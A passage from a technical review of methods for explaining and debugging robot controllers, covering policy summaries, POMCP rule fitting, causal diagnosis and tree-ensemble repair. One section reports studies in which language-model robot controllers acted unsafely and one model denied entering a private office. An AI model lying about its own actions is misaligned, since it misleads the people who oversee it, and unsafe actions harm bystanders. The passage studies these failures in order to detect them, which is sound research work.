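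(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

Both halves of the formula require "not C2". One half also requires C1 to be true, and the other requires it to be false. Since C1 must be one or the other, it makes no difference, and the formula reduces to "not C2".

The same step shortens the cart's description. The first two braking rows differ only in whether the floor is wet, so they merge into "A and B". The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in A, so they merge into "B and not W". An obstacle within 1 metre is always within 1.5 metres, so "A and B" means the same as A. The shortened description is "A or (B and not W)".

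Finally, the system puts the phrases into the sentence template "I [action] when [conditions]". For the cart, this gives "I brake when an obstacle is within 1 metre, or when an obstacle is within 1.5 metres and the floor is not wet." This behaviour is wrong because the cart brakes later on a wet floor, where it needs more room to stop.

### Three kinds of question

The system recognises questions by their form. It treats "When do you brake?" as a request for the states in which the cart takes a given action, and answers with the sentence above.

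The question "What will you do when the floor is wet and an obstacle is within 1.5 metres?" goes in the other direction, from conditions to actions. The system finds the logged states that fit the conditions, groups them by the action the controller took, and describes each group. In these states, the cart brakes when the obstacle is within 1 metre and otherwise drives on.

A person asks "Why didn't you brake?" when they expected the cart to brake and it didn't. If the cart drove on when the floor was wet and a bed was 1.2 metres away, the system compares that situation with the states in which the cart does brake. It reports two differences: the bed was not within 1 metre, and the floor was wet. It leaves out whatever the two sets of states have in common, such as the speed and other details in the log.

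This kind of answer identifies a difference between logged states, but that difference may not be what caused the action. If the hospital only mops its floors at night, every wet-floor state in the log is also a night-time state. A predicate for "it is night" would then separate the braking states from the others just as well as "the floor is wet", and the system might choose either. The engineer can test this by changing only the floor reading in the network's input. If the action changes, the network is responding to the floor reading.

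### The tests

Hayes and Shah applied the system to three kinds of controller: handwritten conditional logic, a table of action values learned by trial and error (tabular reinforcement learning), and a neural network trained by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning). This range supports their claim that the method does not depend on how a controller stores its rules.

One task was pole balancing, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Hayes and Shah compared the system's summary of the controller with an expert's. Pole balancing is awkward to summarize in words because the right action depends on the combination of how far the pole leans and how fast it is swinging, rather than on separate yes-or-no facts.

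Suppose, as a simplified example, that the controller pushes right whenever the pole's angle plus half its rate of swing is above zero, with rightward lean and swing counted as positive. If the pole leans 4 degrees right and swings left at 2 degrees per second, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, so the controller pushes right. If the same pole swings left at 12 degrees per second, the sum is 4 − 6 = −2, so the controller pushes left. Both situations have the same description if the only predicates are "the pole leans right" and "the pole is swinging right". Any formula built from those predicates gives the same answer for both situations, so it must be wrong about one of them.

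How wrong the summary is depends on the formula. The following comparison of possible summaries assumes that all angles up to 10 degrees and all rates up to 20 degrees per second, in either direction, are equally common.

| "I push right when the pole..." | Share of actual right pushes that the summary covers | Share of the states it covers in which the controller pushes left |
|---|---|---|
| leans right and is swinging right | 50% | 0% |
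| leans right | 75% | 25% |
| leans right or is swinging right | 100% | 33% |

The first summary understates what the controller does, and the last overstates it. Any of the summaries may satisfy someone who only wants the general idea. But someone standing where the cart might move needs to know which kind of error the summary makes, and they can't tell that from a fluent sentence. The system could report the two percentages alongside the sentence, since it can calculate them from its log.

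In another test, Hayes and Shah placed parts out of the robot's reach and used its explanations to diagnose the resulting failures. They had created the fault, so they knew the correct diagnosis. The test shows that the method can identify a cause when a suitable predicate exists, but it is weaker evidence about unexpected faults. If the parts had been within reach but too slippery to grip, and no predicate dealt with grip, the explanations could not have included that cause.

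The paper's abstract describes the system as "facilitating fault diagnosis by non-experts", but Hayes and Shah tested it without any human users. Parnin and Orso's programmers often looked straight at a faulty statement without recognising it. A sentence about wet floors is easier to judge than a line of Java, so there is reason to expect better results from Hayes and Shah's system, but their tests did not measure this.

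### What the vocabulary and the log leave out

The method moves some of the work of debugging to an earlier stage, because a programmer must annotate the code and someone must choose the predicates before the system can give useful explanations. If the engineer leaves out the predicate "the floor is wet", the system can't explain why the cart sometimes brakes and sometimes drives on in states that all have the description "an obstacle is within 1.5 metres but not within 1 metre". But the engineer can see the conflict in the log and infer that the controller may be responding to something the predicates don't cover.

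Thresholds also matter. If "an obstacle is near" meant within 3 metres, the phrase would describe most of the cart's braking and much of its ordinary driving.

Gaps in the log are harder to notice. Suppose the cart never met an obstacle between 1 and 1.5 metres away on a wet floor during recording, so the third row of the table is missing. To get short formulas, minimisers commonly treat missing combinations as free to go either way. Such a minimiser will reduce the description to B: "I brake when an obstacle is within 1.5 metres." This agrees with every logged state but is false in exactly the situation where the cart is dangerous. Assuming instead that the cart does not brake in unrecorded states gives the right answer here but would produce mistakes elsewhere. A Reluplex proof does not have this weakness because it covers every input in its range.

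Adding predicates makes descriptions more precise, but the computation needed to minimise them grows exponentially. Three predicates have 8 possible combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. An exact minimiser also has to choose among the possible conditions, in which each predicate can be true, false or absent. Ten predicates give 59,049 of these conditions, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Approximate minimisers, which chip designers have used for decades, avoid the full search but may return a longer formula than necessary. Even a correct sentence explains very little to a person standing next to a robot if it has fifteen conditions.

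Annotation would be much harder for a vision-language-action model. Such a model has no variable for the state of the floor, only camera images, and it outputs small movements instead of calling a function named "brake". Someone would have to build a detector for each predicate and a rule for dividing the movements into named actions. The detectors would probably be neural networks, and any mistakes they made would carry over into the explanations.

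### Testing explanations on people

One way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the robot's behaviour from it. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) does this in a small study of a driving policy. The method extracts logic programs from the responses of the policy's neurons, so the explanation starts from the network rather than from a programmer's list of conditions. Participants saw the policy's camera image with the logic program below it and guessed which of two steering angles the policy would choose. They could also decline to answer, or tick a box if the program didn't help. The paper describes the experiment as minimal and calls for more rigorous studies with people.

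*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) tested spoken-style plans on people in a setting closer to Hayes and Shah's. Participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot had to collect two objects and leave through one of three doors. Participants saw the map and a written sequence of the robot's actions, and after each step they picked one of three possible goals or said they did not know. The study compared different orders for reporting the actions, including one chosen by the paper's method to be informative. Guessing at random would give the right goal in about 4 of the 12 scenarios, a baseline for judging how much an explanation helps.

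The warehouse study's design would suit Hayes and Shah's system well, although the study concerns a robot's current plan and their summaries describe a general rule. Participants could read the cart's summary and predict what the cart will do 1.2 metres from a bed on a wet floor. A second group could look for the fault in the policy, as Parnin and Orso's programmers did, because people may predict a robot's behaviour correctly without noticing that the behaviour is wrong.

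### When a language model gives the account

Some robots can now answer questions without annotations, predicates or templates. A vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes in text and images, can control a robot by calling motion tools, and anyone can ask it in ordinary words what it did and why. The model generates its answer as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer matches a log of the robot's movements.

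*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) compares how models behave in conversation with how they behave when controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty and Robson did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with two Anthropic researchers. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios, presenting each both as a written hypothetical and as a task for a simulated robot under the model's control. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

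In 62 of 100 simulations of another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The Wilson interval for this rate is 52 to 71 percent, so chance in a few runs is unlikely to explain the result. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates.

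The words "knew or suspected" matter because these models often lose track of where the robot is. Denying that it entered the office is misleading if the model suspects it did, but only a mistake if it sincerely believes it stayed in the corridor. The count of 62 combines runs in which the model knew with runs in which it only suspected, and a flat denial is more serious when the model knew.

A log of the robot's position would show whether it entered the private office. The engineer would mark the position variable, define the predicate "the robot is in the private office" from the floor plan, and check whether it was ever true. The answer could still be wrong if the positioning system had drifted by a metre or the boundary on the plan was out of date. But an engineer can check both, and the answer would not depend on how the question was worded or whether the truth was embarrassing.

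A model's statements about what is dangerous are also a poor guide to what it will do. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve vision-language models controlling a simulated robot in 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones. In one hazardous scene, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. When asked directly, ten of the twelve models judged more than 87 percent of the hazardous instructions to be risky. When they controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70 percent of episodes. An engineer therefore can't use a model's risk judgments in place of a test. The gap does not show that the models misreported their intentions, because calling an instruction risky is not a promise to refuse it. *SayDo* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with tasks in six settings, from a single chat question to closed-loop control in a simulator. Safe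 answers in chat did not predict safe control, even though the information that revealed the hazard was available in all six settings.

In about half of the harmful episodes in *Look Before You Jump In*, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. An engineer who read its running commentary afterwards would find no sign that it had taken the cat into account. Hayes and Shah's system would do no better unless someone had included a predicate for an animal in the path of the door. However, if the log of states and actions recorded where the cat was, the engineer could add that predicate after the accident and ask again when the robot closes the door.

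## Checking a planner built on a probabilistic graphical model

Hayes and Shah's system describes a controller by the states it was in when it acted. But many robots have to act without knowing their state for certain. The delivery cart, for example, may not know whether a corridor is clear until it has driven partway down.

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a graphical model of this situation. Each time step has one node for the hidden state, one for the robot's action and one for its observation. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, which determines the probabilities of the next observation. A reward function scores each action in each state. Since the robot can't observe the state directly, it keeps a *belief*, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the robot has done and observed. A policy for a POMDP maps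 beliefs to actions.

After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the action leads, the first factor gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier calculation for the cart's sensor alarm was one such update.

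Tiger, a standard test problem, has only two states. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. If it hears a growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is there becomes 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

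| Growls heard, all on the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |

After one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door still loses points on average, so the agent should listen again. A second growl on the left makes opening that door worthwhile, while a growl on the right would return the belief to 0.5.

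### Why there is no policy to read

Computing the best action for every belief is infeasible in large problems. *Partially observable Monte Carlo planning* (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, plans one decision at a time instead. It stores the belief as a set of particles, each a guess at the complete hidden state. If 850 of 1,000 particles place the tiger on the left, the estimated probability that it is there is 0.85. The planner draws a particle, tries a sequence of actions in a simulator and adds up the rewards. It repeats this thousands of times and records the results in a tree that branches with each action and observation. The robot then takes the action with the highest average reward, updates the particles using the real observation, and searches again.

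During the search, POMCP tries the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average reward so far, n the number of times the planner has tried it, and N the number of simulations that have reached that point in the tree. The second term sends the search back to neglected actions. An engineer sets c by hand, usually to the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If c is too small, a few unlucky simulations can make the planner abandon a good action.

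A programmer could read all this code and find it correct without learning the probability threshold at which the agent opens a door, because no line specifies it. The policy is "never fully computed or stored" (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), and nobody can list it afterwards because there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

### Fitting a rule to recorded decisions

*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) presented XPOMCP, a method that works from a log of beliefs and actions. An expert writes a *rule template*, a logical formula with its numbers left unspecified. For the cart, the template could be "drive fast when the probability that the corridor is clear is at least x". A solver then finds the value of x that makes the rule agree with the most logged decisions.

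Suppose the cart drove fast at probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.55, and slowly at 0.91, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.92 matches seven of the nine decisions, and no threshold matches more. The solver finds it by giving each decision a yes-or-no variable that exempts it from the rule, then minimising the number of exemptions. The expert can also add hard constraints, such as x ≥ 0.9, which the solver must satisfy whatever the log contains.

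The two exceptions are the fast decisions at 0.89 and 0.55. To separate near misses from real surprises, XPOMCP measures how far each exception lies from the nearest of many randomly generated beliefs that satisfy the rule. It uses the Hellinger distance, which for two beliefs p and q is

√(Σᵢ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

and ranges from 0 to 1. The distance to a belief of 0.92 is 0.04 for the first exception and 0.31 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.1, XPOMCP would flag only the second as unexpected.

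### The Tiger experiment

Tiger is small enough to solve exactly, so Mazzi and colleagues knew which of the planner's decisions were wrong. They created faults by lowering c from its correct value of 110 and recorded 50 logs of 1,000 runs at each setting. In their template, the agent listens while its confidence is below one threshold and opens a door once it reaches another. Hard constraints required the same thresholds for both doors and at least 90 percent confidence before opening one.

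For one log with c = 40, the solver set the thresholds at 0.847 for listening and 0.966 for opening, close to the beliefs after one growl and after two. Of the 2,659 decisions, 1,058 broke this rule, many of them trivially, such as by listening at a belief of 0.8471. XPOMCP flagged all 637 wrong decisions and no others. In one of them, the agent opened a door with a 0.5 probability of finding the treasure.

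Mazzi and colleagues compared XPOMCP with *isolation forest*, a general anomaly detector that flags data points that are easy to separate from the rest. They scored the methods by average precision, which summarises how reliable a method's flags are across all cut-offs, and F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. A perfect method scores 1 on both.

| c | Wrong decisions | Average precision: XPOMCP | Average precision: isolation forest | F1: XPOMCP | F1: isolation forest |
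|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.986 | 0.057 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2% | 0.999 | 0.539 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.987 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

The F1 scores are somewhat optimistic for both methods, because Mazzi and colleagues chose the cut-offs that scored best on the test logs. Average precision does not depend on that choice and shows the same gap. However, XPOMCP started from a template that already contained most of the right answer, while isolation forest had only the data. Isolation forest also assumes that anomalies are rare, which is untrue when a quarter of decisions are wrong. The comparison therefore measures how much an expert's knowledge helps on a problem the expert understands well.

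### The mobile robot

The second experiment used a simulated robot on a route of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, which gives 6,561 possible hidden states. The robot chooses one of three speeds and earns more for driving faster, but it loses 100 points if it collides. At full speed, the probability of a collision is 2.8, 11 or 25 percent, depending on the level of obstruction.

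With c set slightly too low (90 instead of 103), the robot made 3,500 decisions in 100 runs. The fitted rule allowed full speed when the probability of a clear segment was at least 0.91, with two alternative conditions for less certain cases. Of the decisions, 33 did not fit the rule, and XPOMCP flagged four of those. In the worst of the four, the robot drove at full speed although its belief gave the three levels of obstruction almost equal probability. By the simulator's figures, that decision had a collision risk of about 13 percent. Mazzi and colleagues could not compute the best policy for this problem, so they inspected the flagged decisions by hand and did not know how many errors XPOMCP missed.

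In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) repeated the test with a simpler template and more values of c.

| c | Fitted threshold for "clear" | Flagged decisions | Failed runs (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 (correct) | 0.911 | 2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.910 | 4 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.898 | 51 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.828 | 171 | 31 |

Flags and failures rise together, which suggests that the flags detect the fault. However, the correctly set planner also produced two flags and no failures, so a flagged decision does not necessarily harm the run. Later methods rank decisions by their effect on the outcome. The fitted threshold fell as the planner got worse, because the solver fits the rule to bad decisions as well as good ones. A fault that affected most decisions could therefore become part of the rule and go undetected unless a hard constraint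 ruled it out.

The fitted rules can also control the planner while it runs. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) used them as a *shield* that blocks unexpected actions. The 2023 version removes such actions before each search and lets an expert cap the risk, for example at a 5 percent chance of collision. The cap is only as accurate as the collision probabilities in the simulator. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) instead builds a temporal-logic specification into the reward of a modified POMCP, so that the planner optimizes for it from the start.

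### Questions about the search tree

XPOMCP summarises many decisions, but a user may want to know why the planner made a particular choice. Recent work uses language models to answer such questions from the tree of simulated futures. Most of it covers Monte Carlo tree search, which POMCP extends to hidden states.

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, explain the decisions of a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search to assign vehicles to passengers. In their framework, a language model translates a question into a logical formula, a program evaluates the formula on the search tree, and the language model puts the result into words. On 620 test questions, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 26 percent for Llama 3.1 alone to 68 percent with the framework. Experts had to define 26 types of question in advance, along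 with the formulas and variables for answering them.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) removed the formulas and gave the recorded tree statistics directly to Llama 3.3. Of 21 answers to questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake, 15 passed every check (Wilson interval 50 to 86 percent). The checks tested whether an answer contained key evidence, not whether it was consistent. The published example gives the risk of moving down as 34.1 percent in one paragraph and 78.4 percent in the next. A newer model might copy the figures more reliably, but a program that reads them from the tree would avoid this kind of error.

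### From a failure back to a setting

Graphical models can also help with diagnosis when the robot's controller does not use one. Hossen, Kharade and colleagues (*CARE*, 2023) developed a method, CaRE, to find wrongly chosen settings in robot navigation software, which can have more than 200 settings. CaRE learns a *causal graph*, in which a link means that changing one variable changes another.

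Correlations alone can suggest the opposite of the true effect. In one experiment, missions with more path-planning failures succeeded more often, because the cost of the obstacles along the route influenced both the failures and mission success. The following invented figures show how this can happen.

| | Missions that succeeded after a planner failure | Missions that succeeded without one |
|---|---|---|
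| High obstacle cost | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Low obstacle cost | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All missions | 72 of 100 (72%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Planner failures reduce success in both rows but appear to increase it in the total, because most of them occur where success is likely anyway. Averaging the rows, weighted by how common each obstacle cost is, corrects this. Half the missions fall in each row, so the success rate would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent if the planner always failed and 70 percent if it never did. This calculation, called *backdoor adjustment*, requires measurements of the common cause, which here is obstacle cost.

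Hossen and colleagues ran a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled robot, through a mission 400 times with randomly chosen settings. They recorded the settings, intermediate measurements such as distance travelled, and two outcomes, energy use and mission success. Their method, CaRE, starts with links between all the variables and removes those that the data or the engineers' constraints rule out. It then follows the paths from settings to outcomes and ranks those paths by average causal effect.

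To check the ranking, the team varied settings from three of the ranks in 50 trials each, in simulation and on a real Husky robot. The top-ranked settings changed energy use the most, with a variance of 64 on the real robot, compared with 27 and 12 for the lower ranks. However, the trials varied one top-ranked setting, the weight given to avoiding obstacles, from 0.01 to 2, far beyond its listed maximum of 0.05. Some of the extra variation may come from this larger change.

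CaRE's diagnoses were 95 percent accurate against known causes. Accuracy is a generous measure here because each fault had only two to four causes, and every harmless setting a method leaves out counts as correct. False alarms are more informative. CaRE raised 13 across the Husky and the smaller Turtlebot 3, while a debugging method based on correlations raised 116. When the team applied the graph from the simulated Husky to a real Turtlebot 3, accuracy fell by 8 percent. A successor, *CURE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2024), uses such a graph to choose better settings as well as to find bad ones.

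Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026), in *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, brought the idea into the robot's planning loop. Their system learns from successful runs. When a safety test rejects a planned movement, it picks out the parameter whose value is least typical of those runs, such as the robot's position at the counter, and suggests a better range for the next attempt. An unusual value is a plausible cause of the rejection, but not necessarily the actual one. Over 5,000 repetitions of a simulated task of moving a milk carton, the system reduced rejected attempts from 4,280 to 2,674 when the original planner was poor, but only from 97 to 87 when it was good.

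### What people have to supply

XPOMCP depends on a sensible template, much as Hayes and Shah's summaries depend on well-chosen predicates. If an expert wrote by mistake that the robot should drive fast when a segment is heavily obstructed, the method would flag many decisions, including decisions to drive fast with 99 percent confidence that the way is clear, which would make the mistake easy to notice. As with the second ACAS Xu property, however, the tool finds a disagreement, and a person has to decide whether the rule or the planner is wrong. A template can also leave out something important. The robot's rule covers only the current segment, so a decision that makes sense for the whole route may look unexpected.

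*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) automates part of this work with a program that searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits recorded runs. Someone still has to define the terms the program can use in those rules.

Causal graphs rely on assumptions that data may not be able to confirm. If two measurements rise and fall together, either could cause the other, or an unrecorded third factor could cause both. CaRE's engineers supplied some of these assumptions, such as that settings do not cause one another and that energy use does not cause a setting. *RADICE* (2025), which concerns computer systems in general, accepts partial causal knowledge because experts seldom have a complete causal model of a complex industrial system.

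CaRE's task was easier because its 400 runs used random settings, so no hidden condition could have influenced which settings the robot received. Logs from ordinary work lack this protection. If hospital staff increase the cart's safety margin in crowded wards, large margins will coincide with late deliveries in the log even if the crowds cause all the delay. An engineer can test whether the margin matters by changing only that setting and repeating the same journeys. After an accident, this may require reconstructing the whole scene in a simulator. The diagnostic method for heavy vehicles in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) avoids this work by using only the recording of the incident, but a recording can't show what would have happened with a different setting.

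## Locating and repairing faulty decisions instead of faulty lines

Every line of the delivery cart's neural network code runs at every step, so a fault-localisation tool gives all the lines the same score. The network's decisions vary from step to step, and some lead to collisions, so a tool can instead treat a decision in a particular state as the possible fault. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that finds such decisions, changes them and tests the policy again.

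### When a decision is a fault

Suppose the cart approaches a parked bed on a wet floor at 2 metres per second, makes a decision every tenth of a second, and needs 2.5 metres to stop. At 2.8 metres from the bed it drives on, which is harmless because it can still brake in time at the next step. At 2.6 metres it drives on again and reaches 2.4 metres, where no action can prevent a collision. It brakes at 0.8 metres, which is the right decision but too late. The decision to change is the one at 2.6 metres, where braking would still have prevented the collision.

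The loop uses a definition from Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. A state is safe if some policy can guarantee that the robot never fails from there, whatever the outcomes of its actions. If T(s, a) is the set of states that action a can lead to from state s, a policy π has a fault at s when

s is safe, and at least one state in T(s, π(s)) is unsafe.

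Under this definition, a policy is not at fault for accidents that no policy could have prevented. The definition also picks out one decision from a long run. If a car turns a corner and 27 steps later accelerates towards a wall, the fault is the acceleration.

The definition does not depend on probabilities, so a decision is a fault even if its bad outcome is extremely rare. Cascioli and colleagues leave for future work the case where a user accepts a small probability of failure.

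### Searching backwards from a failure

The first step is *fuzzing*, which means running the policy in many generated situations to provoke failures. Jain and colleagues start from random states. When an action has several possible outcomes, they favour those closest to a failure. For the cart, this could be the outcome that leaves it nearest to the bed. On most tasks with uncertain outcomes, this produced many more failures than choosing outcomes at random.

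A second program then works backwards along each failed run and checks whether each state was still safe. It tries the available actions and follows all their possible outcomes. A state is safe if some action leads only to safe states, or if the robot can keep cycling through the same states forever without failing. The program found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one.

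In the worst case, this search is very slow because it may re-examine the same states each time a path leads to them. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) constructed a family of problems in which 42 states are enough to create more than a million paths. Their new algorithm avoids re-examining states. It performed similarly to the old one on the existing benchmarks and far better on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

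### Ranking decisions from test runs

The backward search needs a model that gives every possible outcome of every action. The method in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) needs only a way to run the policy. It uses scores from software fault localisation to estimate which of the policy's decisions matter most for success.

In each test run, the method replaces the policy's decisions in some randomly chosen states with a default action, such as repeating the previous action. If the robot returns to a state during the run, the method again uses whichever it used there first, the policy or the default action. For each state, it counts successes and failures separately for runs in which the robot followed the policy there and runs in which it took the default action.

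Suppose the cart makes ten such runs, five of which succeed, and passes through the same three situations in each.

| Situation and policy's decision | Followed: succeeded / failed | Replaced: succeeded / failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed ahead: brake | 5 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91 |
| Junction: brake | 4 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 4/√(5 × 6) = 0.73 |
| Open corridor: drive on | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55 |

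The score uses the Ochiai formula with successes in place of failures. The 5 under the square root is the total number of successes, and the 6 is the number of runs in which the cart followed the policy in that situation. If the formula counted failures, as it does in debugging, braking for the bed would score 0.18 and rank last. In the open corridor, the default action is usually the same as the policy's, so replacing the decision makes no difference.

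To test the rankings, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which follow the original policy only in the highest-ranked states and take the default action elsewhere. They combined four scores by using whichever gave the best result at each point. In pole balancing, a pruned policy needed 31 percent of the states to regain 90 percent of the original performance, compared with 65 percent of the states when they were ranked at random.

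The share of states needed can make a policy look simpler than it is. In the Atari game Demon Attack, 20 percent of the states were enough, but the player's ship spent 98 percent of its steps in those states. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy regained 90 percent of the original policy's performance, partly because the test runs had missed many of the states that the pruned policies later reached.

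A high rank means that a decision matters, but the decision may well be correct. Pouget and colleagues compared a good pole-balancing policy with one that had stopped training early. The two policies chose the same action in 80 percent of the highest-ranked tenth of states, but in only about 64 percent of all states. An engineer who checked only the top of the list would miss most of what was wrong with the weaker policy.

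*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaces the fault-localisation score with an estimate of how much the expected reward would change if the policy acted at random at a given step. In twenty small mazes with lava, its pruned policies performed about as well as those from Pouget's method. Neither paper tested whether the rankings help people understand or debug a policy.

### Changing the decision in a tree ensemble

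Cascioli and colleagues repair policies that are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a state until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score for each action. The ensemble adds up each action's scores across all the trees and picks the action with the highest total. In the experiments, the policies began with 20 trees, each up to five tests deep, trained to imitate neural networks. The loop repairs only the trees and does not fix the faults in the original networks.

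Here is an ensemble of two trees for the cart.

| Leaf | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: wet floor | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Tree 1: dry floor | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tree 2: obstacle within 1.5 m | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tree 2: obstacle 1.5 to 3 m away | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tree 2: obstacle farther away | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On a wet floor 2.6 metres from the bed, braking scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and driving on scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the cart drives on. To fix this fault, the program looks for new leaf values that

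minimise the sum of |new value − old value| over all leaves and actions,

on the condition that in every faulty state, the faulty action scores less than some other available action. An optimiser for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear conditions with yes-or-no choices, solves this problem. Raising the brake score in the "1.5 to 3 m" leaf to 0.41 is enough.

Sometimes no choice of leaf values corrects every faulty decision, because two states may reach the same leaf in every tree even though braking is wrong in one and driving on is wrong in the other. The program then adds a tree that separates the two states and tries again.

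An engineer could instead retrain the policy on examples of safe behaviour, as in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*. But retraining does not guarantee that the policy will decide differently in any particular state.

### Why one repair is not enough

The repair guarantees only that the policy chooses a different action, which may also be unsafe. If the cart could swerve as well as brake, the new policy might swerve into a wall. A changed policy also reaches states that the old one never visited, and fuzzing covers only a sample of runs. The loop therefore repeats the fuzzing, analysis and repair, and keeps all earlier faults as conditions so that they can't return.

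When fuzzing finds no new faults, an off-the-shelf verifier tries to prove that the policy is safe in the model. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, that run goes back into the fault analysis. Cascioli and colleagues proved that this loop ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited. In the experiments, they limited the loop to 72 hours.

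### Results on 47 planning tasks

The benchmarks include stacking blocks, sorting aircraft parts, driving a truck that must not overshoot the end of a road, and three control problems with continuous states. On 9 of the 47 benchmark versions, the loop ran out of time or memory without producing a result. On another 3, no policy can be safe. On the remaining 35, the share of starting states from which the policy could fail always fell, and on 21 of them it fell to 0.0 percent. Verifiers proved 9 of the repaired policies safe.

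Cascioli and colleagues compared their repair with a simpler method, *penalty trees*. For each fault, this method adds a tree that lowers the score of the faulty action in exactly the state where the fault occurs. Both methods received the same list of faults. The table shows one version of each of six tasks.

| Task | Unsafe starts before | After leaf repair | After penalty trees | Runs reaching the goal before | After leaf repair |
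|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 22.4% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Sorting aircraft parts | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Truck, one-way road | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Truck, icy one-way road with parking | 99.9% | 21.1% | 99.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Truck, icy two-way road | 100% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Stacking blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% |

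Repair often made policies more likely to reach their goals, since a truck that crashes, for example, can't complete its delivery. In block stacking, however, the repaired policy reached the goal much less often and went round in circles. The repair doesn't discourage circling because it counts as safe. On some other tasks, the policy never reached the goal before or after the repair, so the experiment could not detect any loss.

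The verifier rarely found unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed, but it made a large difference on icy two-way roads. For the version in the table, fuzzing alone left 29.3 percent of starts unsafe. Adding the verifier to the loop reduced that share to zero, and the verifier then proved the policy safe.

The continuous tasks were harder to analyse, and the verifier ran out of memory on all of them. When the simulated car made a decision every 0.4 time units, the loop eliminated the observed failures, but with steps of 0.05 or 0.01 the fault analysis also ran out of memory. This is a serious limitation because robots often make many decisions a second.

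### How far a fix spreads

The comparison with penalty trees is good evidence that fixes can carry over to similar states. In the car-following task, penalty trees corrected all 2,224 listed faults but left the share of unsafe starts unchanged, while changing the leaves eliminated the observed failures. For the larger tasks, Cascioli and colleagues measured safety from 10,000 random starting states not used for debugging. Even with no failures in that sample, up to about 3 in 10,000 starts could still be unsafe.

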